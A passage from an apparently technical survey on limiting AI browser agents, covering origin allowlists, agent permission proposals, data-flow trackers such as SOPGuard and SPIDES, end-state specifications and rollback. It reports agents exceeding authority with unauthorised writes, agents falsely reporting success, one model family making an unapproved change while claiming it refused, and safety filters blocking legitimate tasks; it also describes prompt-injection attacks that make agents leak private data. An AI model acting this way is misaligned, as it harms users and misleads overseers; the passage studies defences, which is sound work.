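| https://bank.example | The bank asks the user to confirm the payment | Reading balances, perhaps making transfers |
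| https://mail.example | The shop emails a login code | Reading all the user's mail |

If the list of permitted origins omits the "www" version of a shop's address, the agent may never see the shop, because the "www" makes it a different origin. If the list omits the payment company, the agent can fill a cart and then find a blank space where the card form should be. A user who runs into this a few times will probably permit every origin, which removes the list's protection.

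A better remedy is to keep sensitive origins off the agent's list and let the user handle those steps. The origin set limits only what the agent can read and do, so the browser can still show the user the card form. Chrome already works partly like this. It asks for confirmation before the agent visits certain banking and medical sites or signs in with Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. The agent also tries to pause before a purchase so that the user can approve or complete it. This approach requires someone to be present, so an agent that reorders coffee filters at night would have to wait at the checkout until the user returns in the morning.

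Asking the user to approve every new origin is less promising. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice or act on warnings, and frequent prompts led to less secure behaviour. A shopper who has approved four harmless addresses in a row will probably approve the fifth without checking it.

Allowing every subdomain of a site is convenient but can make the list too wide. An entry for https://*.shop.example, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain, covers www.shop.example and keeps working when the shop moves its checkout to a new subdomain. It also admits the customer forum, where anyone can post text for the agent to read, and perhaps an old test server that nobody maintains. On a service that gives each customer a subdomain, the asterisk would admit pages controlled by strangers. Chromium's code has a switch for whether the check on new origins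 works by site, so its developers evidently considered the same trade-off.

An allowlist with only one exact origin can still permit too much, because the planted customer review and the form for changing the delivery address were both on https://shop.example.

Lists written for a whole organisation have a similar weakness on a larger scale. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, names two policies, GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs and GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs, that control which addresses auto browse may act on. In May 2026 the page said that auto browse was not yet available to managed users, although Berschadski was describing how employees use it by August. An organisation-wide list has to include every site that any permitted task needs. If the list has 40 sites and ordering coffee requires three, an agent ordering coffee can also act on 37 sites it doesn't need,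 possibly including payroll. A company can use such a list as an outer limit, but least privilege requires a smaller list for each task.

### Permissions in the WebDriver BiDi protocol

Many agents control an ordinary browser through an automation protocol, a set of commands that lets one program operate another. W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026), the current draft standard for one such protocol, describes it as "a mechanism for remote control of user agents", meaning browsers and similar software. Its designers had software testing in mind. A tester controls both the test program and the browser and has no reason to protect one from the other, so the protocol gives the program almost unlimited control of the browser.

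In November 2026, Google engineers proposed a restricted session for AI agents. According to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026), the agent would start with only default permissions and have to request any others. An access control list would record which origins the agent may visit, which commands it may send and which events it may receive. Events are messages from the browser, such as a notice that a page has loaded. Some can include data from the page, so permission to receive them can also let the agent read page content. Each permission could apply to the whole session or only to certain tabs.

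The browser could also mark the tabs that an AI is operating, and the user could withdraw permissions, pause the session or stop the agent. *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives an example close to the coffee-maker task. A user could let the agent look for products on a shopping site but keep it off an outside payment site.

This would put the check in the browser, where a link or a redirect can't easily get around it. Commands also give finer control than a plain list of websites. For example, one could let the agent open and read both the review site and the shop but click and type only in the shop. This would give agents made by any company something close to Chrome's read-only and read-writable sets. The engineers want other browsers to adopt the mechanism too, but it is still a prototype, and Google has not decided whether to include it in Chrome.

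The proposal does not close the semantic gap, as its documents acknowledge. A permission to click covers the command and the origin, which are the same for every button on the page, including a delete button. On the shop's site, an agent allowed to click "Add to cart" can also click "Subscribe monthly" or "Close my account".

Preventing an agent from clicking is safer, but it rules out most purchases. An agent that may only visit and read pages can still change an account, because some unsubscribe and confirmation links take effect as soon as the browser opens them.

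## Controlling data that moves between permitted websites

An origin set permits each website separately. Suppose the user has permitted https://shop.example and https://mail.example, because the shop sends its login codes by email. The agent reads a code in the inbox and types it into the shop's login form, as the user wanted. It could also type the rest of the inbox into the shop's delivery notes without leaving a permitted origin. Making the mail site read-only wouldn't prevent this, because the agent only reads from the mail site and writes to the shop.

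A disclosure like this is a side effect that doesn't appear in the account records. The mailbox is unchanged, and the shop has an ordinary order with a long delivery note. Neither account records where the note's text came from, so an enforcer has to track the data while the agent works.

SOPGuard, a system published in June 2026, controls data moving between permitted websites by tracking which origin each piece of text came from. SPIDES, published in October 2026, instead tracks whether an attacker could have written the text and who is allowed to read it.

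### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard to extend the same-origin policy to agents. They call the page that data comes from the source and the page it goes into the sink. If the two have different origins, the agent has created a cross-origin flow, even if it summarised or reworked the data on the way. SOPGuard handles such flows in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database along with the page's origin.
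2. When the agent derives something new from what it has read, such as an average of several figures, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The new text gets the origins of all of them.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's origins.
4. If any of them differs from the sink's origin, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows a pop-up that names the origins, with buttons to approve or deny.

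Each text *x* has a set of origins attached to it, *O*(*x*). The agent must ask before typing *x* into a page with origin *k* if *O*(*x*) contains any origin other than *k*.

The researchers added this check to the open-source browser BrowserOS by changing the tools the agent uses to read pages and type text. A hijacked agent might therefore get around it by putting data into a web address instead of a form.

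Step 2 relies on the model to label the origins of its own text, even though the model may be hijacked. A more cautious rule would attach every origin in the agent's history to everything it writes, but after a few pages almost any typing would trigger a pop-up. In tests with 2 to 10 origins, GPT-5.4's labels closely matched those of human annotators, with an average overlap of at least 0.955 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the cautious rule scored low throughout. Wang and colleagues also wrote attacks to mislead the model about where its text came from. The attacks raised the violation rate only slightly in 100 sampled cases, though the researchers accept that stronger ones may exist.

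### How often agents leak data

The same team built SOPBench, a benchmark made mostly of synthetic web pages, to measure the problem. In the benign tests, the user asks for a summary of a page with private data in an embedded frame. BrowserOS copied that data into the outer page in every run, with all three models tested. When the agent instead visited the two pages one after the other, without planted instructions, the researchers saw no leaks.

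In the tests with an attack, the agent first does a task on one of ten kinds of private page, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then visits one of five kinds of page where an attacker has planted instructions to disclose what it saw. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for.

ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked data in 99 of 150 runs. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 3% for recruitment data leaking to Reddit to 100% for most kinds of data leaking to Google Forms. Google Forms attacks probably succeed so often because the attacker can control the whole page and the user has asked the agent to fill in the boxes. When the researchers used another model to refine the planted text over repeated attempts, the lowest rate for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 rose from 3% to 31%. Newer models would probably leak less often.

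SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero in tests with and without attacks. But the researchers count any flow the user approves as authorised, so this result does not rule out leaks that a hurried user approves. It is also unclear how SOPGuard caught the frame leaks, since the tools as described label everything they read with the current page's origin.

The effect on ordinary work was small. With GPT-5.4, the score on Mind2Web, a test of general web tasks, fell from 0.328 to 0.324, and none of the differences on the four benchmarks was statistically significant. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the extra model calls cost money. The team also tried five detectors that look for planted instructions, but none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed almost nothing but flagged 44% of clean Google Forms pages.

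### SPIDES and its labels

SPIDES uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software attaches labels to data and passes them on to anything derived from it. In *SPIDES*, each element of a page has two labels:

- Integrity is Trusted if the website's operator vouches for the content and Untrusted if somebody else wrote it, as with a customer review.
- Readers is the set of parties that may see the content, made up of the user and any number of origins. Content that everyone may read is Public.

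The operator writes these labels into the page's HTML. The user keeps a list of operators they trust to label honestly, and SPIDES labels everything from other websites Untrusted and Public.

The agent's context, meaning everything the model has seen so far in the task, also has a label, which starts as Trusted and Public. When the model sees content with integrity *I* and readers *R*, the context becomes Untrusted if *I* is Untrusted, and it keeps only the readers who are also in *R*. The label therefore never becomes less strict during a task.

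SPIDES hides any content that would make the context label more restrictive and shows the model a placeholder such as [var_2] instead. The agent can type a placeholder into a form without knowing what it stands for. If it needs something from the hidden text, it can send a question to a separate, quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The answer becomes another placeholder, so an attacker who controls the quarantined model still can't make it click anything. The agent can also read the hidden text itself, but the context then takes on the text's labels.

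Before each action, SPIDES applies a rule that depends on the kind of action and its target:

| Action | When the agent may proceed without asking |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | Always |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a trusted website | Nothing Untrusted is in the context or the input |
| Typing without submitting, or acting on an untrusted website | The same condition holds, or the destination is a permitted reader of both the context and the input |
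| Running arbitrary code | Never |

The ban on code is a limitation for newer models that work best by writing short scripts. The "or" in the third row matters more because it lets the agent send private data anywhere if nothing Untrusted has influenced it, on the assumption that no attacker can then be behind the decision. SPIDES therefore protects against attackers much better than against the agent's own mistakes. In the SOPBench frame test, the rule would let the agent copy the frame's contents into the outer page if both websites were trusted and their private data was correctly labelled, whereas SOPGuard would ask first.

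### Copying a delivery address

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the coffee maker and send it to the address in a sister's email. The mail site's operator didn't write the email, so its label is Untrusted, with the user and https://mail.example as readers. Under SPIDES, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent opens the email and sees only a placeholder, [var_1]. Its context is still Trusted and Public.
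2. It asks the quarantined model for the postal address and gets [var_2], which has the same labels as the email.
3. It goes to the shop and puts the coffee maker in the cart. These clicks need no approval because the context is still Trusted.
4. It tries to type [var_2] into the address field. The input is Untrusted and the shop is not one of its readers, so SPIDES asks the user.
5. If the user approves, the agent places the order. Under the published rule this click needs no further approval, because the agent still hasn't seen the address.

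SOPGuard would also ask once, at step 4, because the address came from the mail site. The two systems differ when the address comes from somewhere else:

| Where the address came from | SPIDES labels | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sister's email | Untrusted; user and mail site | Asks | Asks |
| The user's own contacts page on the mail site, if its operator vouches for it | Trusted; user and mail site | Asks | Allows |
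| The user's account page at the shop | Trusted; user and shop | Allows | Allows |

Neither system can check whether the address is right. If a stranger sends an email that claims to be from the sister, SOPGuard's pop-up shows the same two origins as it would for a genuine email. The user has to read the address and notice that the sister doesn't live there.

A specification could spare the user this interruption by giving the agent permission in advance to copy one postal address from this email into the shop's address field. It would still forbid the agent to copy the rest of the inbox, but it would not protect the user from the forged email.

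### Tests of SPIDES

To test SPIDES, its developers built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Of the ordinary tasks, 22 require data to cross between origins. To simulate the worst case, the test software replaces the model's next actions with the ones the attacker wants whenever the attacker's instructions reach the model. The attack figures therefore mostly measure which attacks each defence fails to stop once the model follows the attacker's instructions, and they should become outdated more slowly than the SOPBench rates.

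The comparison includes Untrusted Content Masking, or UCM, which Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, describe. UCM also hides untrusted text behind a quarantined model, but that model may give the agent only answers of a fixed type, such as a number, a date or yes/no. Here are the *SPIDES* results for two of the five models:

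| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed, Claude Opus 5.5 | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 95.7% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| SOPGuard | 93.2% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 53.2% |
| UCM | 67.5% | 6.4% | 48.9% | 5.4% |
| SPIDES | 86.1% | 0% | 67.1% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than with no defence, partly because SPIDES hid passwords from the main model. This avoided some refusals from the provider's safety filters, which blocked some tasks that involved passwords or phishing emails.

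UCM stopped every planted instruction but not every piece of false data. A yes/no answer can't carry a command, but an attacker can still make it wrong. For example, if the agent is choosing among several items, a manipulated answer can lead it to pick the attacker's. With SPIDES, a revealed answer makes the context Untrusted, so the user has to approve what the agent does next on a trusted website.

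The table makes SOPGuard look worse than it is, because only 17 of the 56 attacks try to disclose private data to another origin, which is the harm SOPGuard was built to prevent. Another 28 try to make the agent do something unauthorised, and the remaining 11 leak data within a single origin.

SPIDES also costs more than SOPGuard and requires more user approvals, at 1.84 per completed task compared with 0.22. The tests assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request. Tasks with SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 each, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an unprotected agent.

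The zeros in the table also depend on correct labels. On a trusted website, SPIDES treats any unlabelled element as Trusted and Public, so if an operator forgets to label the reviews, SPIDES gives them the same trust as the operator's own text. Labelling the untrusted parts of a site may not be much work. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted content on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. When they had a model infer the rules from the page's structure, with all text removed, it missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 6% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. But SPIDES also needs reader sets, and who may read a message is probably much harder to infer from a page's structure than who wrote it.

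### Whether the origin is the right unit

The SPIDES paper argues that applying the same-origin policy to agents is neither necessary nor sufficient, and it supports each point with an example from MicroNet. In the harmless example, the user asks the agent to check a discount on a speaker. The agent reads the product's name on a deals website and looks up the regular price on a shopping search engine, so the name has to move between origins. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. SPIDES requested no approvals in 21 runs and requested approval nine times in total across the other four, for reasons other than the change of origin.

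In the harmful example, a private message on a social network instructs the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile on the same site. SOPGuard did not prompt the user because the origin never changed, and the disclosure succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked it every time.

Trail of Bits takes nearly the opposite view and proposes a stricter origin rule than SOPGuard's. An agent whose context includes content from one origin could send requests only to that origin. If the context includes content from two or more origins, the agent could send no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. The rule needs no labels from websites and doesn't rely on a model to trace its own sources. But it would stop the agent from carrying a login code from the mail site to the shop, or from looking up the price of the speaker.

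The social network example is the stronger argument against relying on origins, because users have no chance to stop a leak that triggers no question, whereas 33 unnecessary questions waste their time. The main advantage of origins is that browsers already have them, while the labels in SPIDES exist only where operators have written them. A browser company could therefore add something like SOPGuard now, without waiting for websites to cooperate.

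SPIDES also still relies partly on origins, because its reader sets are lists of origins. In the social network example, the recovery address and the public profile belonged to the same origin, so SPIDES allowed the agent to type the address into the profile. It stopped the agent only at the "Save changes" button, because a click on a trusted website requires a Trusted context. SPIDES assumes that pages don't save automatically as the user types, and a profile page that did so would have published the address.

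Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which *Capable but Careless* (2026) draws on, suggests that both units are too coarse. It holds that data shared in one setting comes with norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. The shop may use the sister's address to deliver a parcel but may not print it in a public review, even though both uses send the same data to the same origin.

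An agent can also disclose information without copying any text. *AgentTell* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent's choices on one website can reveal what it saw on another, without any text from an attacker. For example, an agent might check the user's calendar and then pick the only delivery slot when the user is at home. The shop learns something about the calendar, though the agent typed nothing from it. SOPGuard checks text, so it would probably miss this disclosure. SPIDES would allow the click as long as the calendar was Trusted. The Trail of Bits rule would prevent the disclosure, but it would also stop the agent from booking the delivery.

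### The cost of a tainted context

Label tracking adds little burden while the agent can work with placeholders. It becomes burdensome once the agent has to read untrusted text itself, because the system can't determine which later actions the text influenced and must treat all of them as possibly influenced. Security researchers call such a context tainted.

In the coffee-maker example, if the agent reveals the sister's email before going to the shop, SPIDES requires approval for six actions: opening the shop, searching, choosing the product, adding it to the cart, typing the address and placing the order. If the agent fills the cart before revealing the email, only three actions need approval: returning to the shop, typing the address and placing the order. If it never reveals the email, only one action needs approval.

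An agent that knows the rules can take them into account when it plans. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia that sees its own context label and the policy for each tool. Before it reveals untrusted text, it must explain why and list the actions it will take afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the text, or vouch for it, so that the context stays Trusted. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. However, a user who overlooks an instruction planted in the email approves that too.

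On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval when using the model o3-mini. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%, and one with labels but no placeholders or planning completed 35.5%. The model is old, so the differences between the agents are more informative than the scores. Label tracking interrupts the user less often than asking about every consequential action, though more often than an agent that never asks.

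How much it helps depends on the task. On WASP, a set of tests on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals, because the tasks were to post a given comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do either without reading what other users had written. Choosing a coffee maker based on its reviews is harder. The agent can have the quarantined model rate each review, but it has to learn the ratings to choose a machine, and learning them taints its context.

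## Specifying permitted end states and what must stay unchanged

Origin sets and data labels restrict what an agent does during a task. An agent can obey both and still order three coffee makers, or none. To rule that out, a specification must describe the permitted end states. It does this with obligations, which are changes the agent must produce, and invariants, which are parts of the state the agent must leave unchanged.

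### Obligations and invariants

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, specify tasks in this form for BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on self-hosted websites modelled on services such as Gmail, Amazon and Booking. In one task, the user asks the agent to mark five unread invoice emails as read. The agent must change those five messages and no others. It may search for them, use labels or open them one at a time, because the benchmark looks only at the difference between the site's records before and after the run. It scores that difference as follows, counting a result below 0 as 0:

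score = (Σ *w*ₚ*ρ*ₚ) / (Σ *w*ₚ) − Σ *λ*ₙ

Here *ρ*ₚ, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of obligation *p* that the agent met, and *w*ₚ is that obligation's weight. The last sum adds up the penalties *λ*ₙ for each invariant the agent violated. An agent that marks four of the five invoices scores 0.8, and one that marks all five and also an unrelated message scores 1 minus a penalty. Both fail, because a run passes only with a full score and no penalty. An agent that does nothing scores 0, since keeping an invariant earns no credit.

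The evaluator pairs each invoice with its own change in the records. A looser rule, such as "five more messages are now read", would pass an agent that marked a newsletter as read instead of one of the invoices.

### The coffee maker as a difference between two states

The coffee-maker task fits the same form. Call the shop's records *s*₀ before the task and *s*₁ after it. Their difference, Δ(*s*₀, *s*₁), is the set of records that appeared, changed or disappeared in between. Let *M* be the changes that fulfil an obligation and *B* the bookkeeping that any such purchase involves. Whatever remains is a side effect:

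side effects = Δ(*s*₀, *s*₁) \ (*M* ∪ *B*)

The backslash removes everything in the second set from the first. The end state is permitted if every obligation has a matching change in *M* and no side effects remain. Suppose the agent buys a $48 machine and the records differ in six places:

| Change in the shop's records | Status |
|---|---|
| New order: one coffee maker, $48, to the saved address | Obligation |
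| New payment of $48 | Bookkeeping |
| Stock of that model falls from 12 to 11 | Bookkeeping |
| New monthly coffee subscription | Side effect |
| New default payment card | Side effect |
| Newsletter setting switches from off to on | Side effect |

If the agent had ordered two machines in separate orders, only one order could match the obligation, and the other would be a side effect.

Recording *s*₀ also closes a loophole in the plain-language specification, which the agent could satisfy by replacing the saved address before ordering. If the obligation refers to the address in *s*₀, an order to the new address does not fulfil it.

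Comparing states is a poor way to detect reading. The mail site usually marks an unread email as read when the agent opens it, which shows up in the comparison, but opening an email the user has already read changes nothing. The specification can still catch some consequences of reading, for example by requiring the order's delivery note to be empty, but enforcing the ban on reading email requires limiting what the agent can read.

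On a real site, the enforcer also can't inspect the shop's database, so it can only compare what the user's account shows, such as the order history, address book and list of subscriptions. The stock count doesn't matter much here, but a setting that the shop doesn't display could change undetected.

### Forbidding some changes or all the rest

The original coffee-maker specification prohibited a subscription and a change of address. This list of prohibitions is short and easy to read, but it omits the payment card and newsletter changes in the table, so it would allow both.

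*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a weakness in safety benchmarks whose designers write the checks before any agent has caused harm. An agent that does damage in a way the designers didn't foresee may not trigger a check. For example, a check that watches one destination for stolen data can miss data sent elsewhere.

A specification can forbid every change it doesn't expressly permit. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) takes this approach for tests on business databases. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does much the same for 507 customer-service and other business cases. Its evaluator compares the final records with an ideal version and rejects extras such as a duplicate support ticket or a change to an unrelated object.

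*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the set difference to the agent's actions instead of the records. It takes the agent's writes (actions that change something) and removes those the user authorised, with a small allowance for bookkeeping. It also has a strict rule for ambiguous requests. If the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and Alice sent two with that subject, no writes are authorised until the agent asks which one the user meant.

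Forgetting to forbid a harmful change lets it through, possibly without anyone noticing, whereas leaving a harmless change off a list of permitted ones causes a false alarm that somebody will notice and can fix. Listing the permitted changes and forbidding everything else is therefore the better default for a repeated purchase at one shop, where the author of the list can learn which routine record changes to expect. On an unfamiliar site, false alarms may be so frequent that a short list of forbidden changes is the only practical option.

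### Changes the agent did not cause

Other people and the website also change the records. A new invoice may arrive while the agent is marking the old ones. The user's partner may order coffee filters from the same account, or a subscription may renew at midnight. A specification that compares *s*₁ with the state before the task counts all of these changes as the agent's.

A more accurate baseline is the state the account would have reached if the agent had done nothing. Researchers can estimate it on a test system by restoring the database and letting the same amount of time pass without the agent. On Khurdi's test system, only columns that record clock times varied between replays from the same starting data, so the evaluator ignores such columns. This method doesn't work on a live shop, where the same period can't be replayed without the agent.

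An enforcer on a live site can instead log the agent's own writes and ignore everyone else's. The log also records changes that the agent later reverses. For example, an agent might subscribe to monthly coffee to get the 10 per cent discount, place the order and then cancel the subscription. Comparing the site's records from before and after would not reveal the subscription, but the log would show that the agent created and cancelled it.

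A log of writes is less useful for changes the server makes under its own rules. Suppose the shop enrols every buyer in a loyalty scheme. The agent's only write was the order, so the enrolment does not appear in the log. Under the do-nothing baseline, the enrolment counts as an effect of the agent, because it would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. The author of the specification then has to decide whether it belongs in *B*.

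### Earlier attempts to do without a list

Before language models could operate websites, researchers tried to discourage side effects without listing them. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under a baseline such as doing nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because no later action can restore it. If the baseline is the starting state instead, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything.

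Alexander Turner and colleagues followed in 2019 with attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In simplified form, the agent's reward *R* for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes:

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue the *i*-th of *n* other goals afterwards, ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The method worked in small simulated worlds. In 2020, Turner's group extended it to SafeLife, a more complex game based on Conway's Game of Life.

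This penalty doesn't transfer easily to browser agents. Somebody would have to estimate *Q*ᵢ for websites that the agent can't simulate. The penalty also measures lost options, which are not quite what users care about. If the agent starts a subscription that it can cancel in two clicks, its later options barely change, so the penalty is small even though the user never wanted the subscription. The benchmarks in this section use explicit specifications instead.

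### How often agents leave unwanted changes

The largest audit found few unrequested changes. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three business platforms and checked only whether the requested state existed. They then reviewed every state-changing request in about 5,800 runs, roughly half by agents that write terminal commands and half by agents with a fixed set of tools. On tasks that only asked for information, the terminal agents wrote to the platform in 9 of 465 cases and the tool-using agents in 2 of 466. In one such task, the user asked for a news feed's access token, and agents built on three of the four models tried to replace it. Another agent created two problem records when the user had asked for one, and the original check scored this as a success.

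The researchers left browser agents out of the audit because of the semantic gap, meaning that a click that submits a form looks the same in the log as one that opens a menu. They also used simple tasks, and they warn that one unintended write could trigger further changes in systems with more automatic rules.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* found far more unauthorised writes than Bechard and colleagues did. Across 11 models and 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, they occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The four models that Bechard and colleagues tested are among the 11, and they made unauthorised writes in 5.5% to 13.4% of runs, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. Each task in this benchmark contains a deliberate trap, such as a lookalike email or a linked ticket. Most violations came from ambiguous requests, which led to violations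 in 38.8% of runs. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised write.

In BreakingWeb, Yin and colleagues tested browser agents on websites they had altered to make tasks harder, adding decoy records, temporary errors and false confirmations. Six agents that read pages as text attempted 3,114 tasks on these sites. In roughly 330 of them, the agent met every obligation but violated an invariant, so a check of the obligations alone would have passed it. Agents would presumably commit fewer violations on unaltered sites, or with the stronger models released since.

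### Failed tasks and false reports

An agent that gives up halfway can also leave changes behind. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, sort runs by what the agent reports and by the state of the records afterwards. Their 28 tasks use Windows desktop programs, including dental and payroll software, but the same classes apply to a half-finished order on a website. These are the results for three of the six agents, with instructions written by experts:

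| Outcome | Agent's report | Records afterwards | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid success | Done | Correct | 78.6% | 3.6% | 42.9% |
| Invalid success | Done | Wrong | 10.7% | 0% | 28.6% |
| Valid failure | Not done | Undamaged | 10.7% | 96.4% | 21.4% |
| Invalid failure | Not done | Damaged | 0% | 0% | 7.1% |

Reintjes and colleagues define atomicity as the combined share of valid successes and valid failures. GPT-5.4 reached 100% atomicity mainly because it completed almost no tasks, which is also how a ban would score well. Each agent tried each task once, so a single task shifts an agent's score by 3.6 percentage points and small differences mean little.

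Invalid successes are particularly troublesome because nobody has a reason to look for them. In one run, the agent reported that it had added a new dental patient and returned a plausible record, but the database held the wrong insurance number.

Agents often wrongly report success on websites too. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on mock shopping, travel and document sites that log events such as adding an item to the basket. With OpenManus as the harness, the program around the model, GPT-5.6 Luna declared all 152 tasks finished, but the log confirmed only 59% of them. With OpenHands, the same model declared 63.8% finished and the log confirmed 62.5%. The false reports therefore depend heavily on the harness. WebPageBench checks less than a full specification would, because its conditions only list events that must happen. An agent could apparently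 pass after also buying something the user didn't want.

The page's own confirmation isn't reliable either. In some BreakingWeb tasks, the site returns a success message but saves nothing. Agents failed 70% of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted an Amazon return, received the false confirmation and finished without checking the order's status. A harness that enforces an end state should therefore load the order history itself after the agent stops.

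### When the check is wrong

A check can also reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. OSWorld, a desktop benchmark that checks the final state of the machine, rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 runs. WorkArena, which checks particular records and fields in business software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. The samples are small, but a check on named fields is plausibly more reliable than one that has to anticipate many kinds of finished document.

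The review covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often these benchmarks pass a run that did harm. A wrongly rejected run only lowers a score in a benchmark, but the same error in a shop could cancel an order the user wanted.

Testing an agent in advance doesn't remove the need to check each task. Khurdi ran nine models repeatedly on the same 20 tasks and found no combination of model and task that caused damage every time. In the main development set, 13 combinations caused damage at least once, and a single test run would have missed the damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two most capable models tested, pushed through a change that needed a board's approval in 5 of 32 runs. One family of models made this change while saying it had refused.

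### From detection to prevention

All these checks run after the agent has acted. If a check finds an unwanted subscription, the shop has already created it, and the harness can only report it. Preventing such changes requires a way to hold them back or undo them.

Databases have long solved this problem with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to whole tasks. The agent's work commits, meaning that it becomes final, only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves every invariant. Otherwise the system rolls the changes back or compensates for them. *Cordon* (2026) states what has to be true before a task *T* commits:

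commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

The task must be valid under *C*, which combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. *E* is the set of external effects, such as outgoing emails, which must still be staged (waiting for release). *W* and *D* are local state that the system must be able to restore.

In the coffee-maker task, the natural commit step is pressing the "Place order" button. The harness can stop the agent before that step, read the review page and compare the item, total and address with the specification. The harness presses the button only if they match.

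However, only the order is still pending at that point. If the agent replaced the saved address on the way to the checkout, the shop applied the change immediately, and not pressing the button won't undo it. The harness also has to compare the account settings with *s*₀ and restore any that differ. Software that holds back the request to change the address would make this repair unnecessary, provided it could recognise the request.

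### Undoing what the agent did

Restoring an old setting is easy if the harness recorded it, but many other changes are harder to reverse. *Atomix* (2026), which also holds effects back until a commit step, notes that going back to a saved checkpoint restores the agent's memory but does not undo an email or a booking. The harness can only compensate for these, for example by sending a correction or cancelling the booking.

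Khurdi distinguishes two reasons why a change may be irreversible. Sometimes the software can't undo it, as with some deletions and messages that have left the system. In other cases the software can reset the record, but the harm was in the act itself. For instance, resetting the status of an unapproved change doesn't supply the approval the agent skipped.

Repairs can also cause side effects. An agent told to remove a stranger's address might delete the user's work address too. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores each repair from 1 to 5 on how much unnecessary damage it does. A specification should cover the repair as well as the original task, with *s*₀ as the state to restore.

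*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. According to the survey, payments, messages and records in outside systems often can't be undone because the agent doesn't own them.

### What real websites offer

Several popular services have features that a harness could use, although their designers built them for people:

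| Service | Before a change takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub and GitLab | Proposed changes wait for someone to merge them | A new change can reverse the old one |
| Google Docs | Edits can wait as suggestions | Version history |
| Gmail | Drafts, and a delay of up to 30 seconds after "Send" | Deleted mail stays in the bin for 30 days |
| Amazon | Cart and order review page | Cancellation before dispatch, and returns for many items |
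| Booking.com | Review before the final booking | Free cancellation on some rates |

GitHub and GitLab come closest to a full transaction for file changes, because they hold a whole set of edits in one place while a person or program checks it. But opening the pull or merge request may send notifications that can't be unsent.

Gmail's "Undo" button works by delaying the message, so it is a form of staging. A harness that used it would have to finish its check within 30 seconds, whereas checking a draft has no deadline. Amazon's "Buy Now" button skips the cart, so a harness that uses the cart for staging should block that button.

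None of these services appears to let an outside agent collect changes to orders, addresses and subscriptions and apply them all at once. This is even harder when a task spans two websites. Suppose the agent orders the coffee maker and then emails the user's sister to say when it will arrive. Neither the shop nor Gmail can hold its step until the other's has succeeded. The safest sequence is to place the order, check it, and then send the email, because the user can usually cancel an order but can't take back an email that the sister has read.

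## Blocking prohibited side effects at the network request

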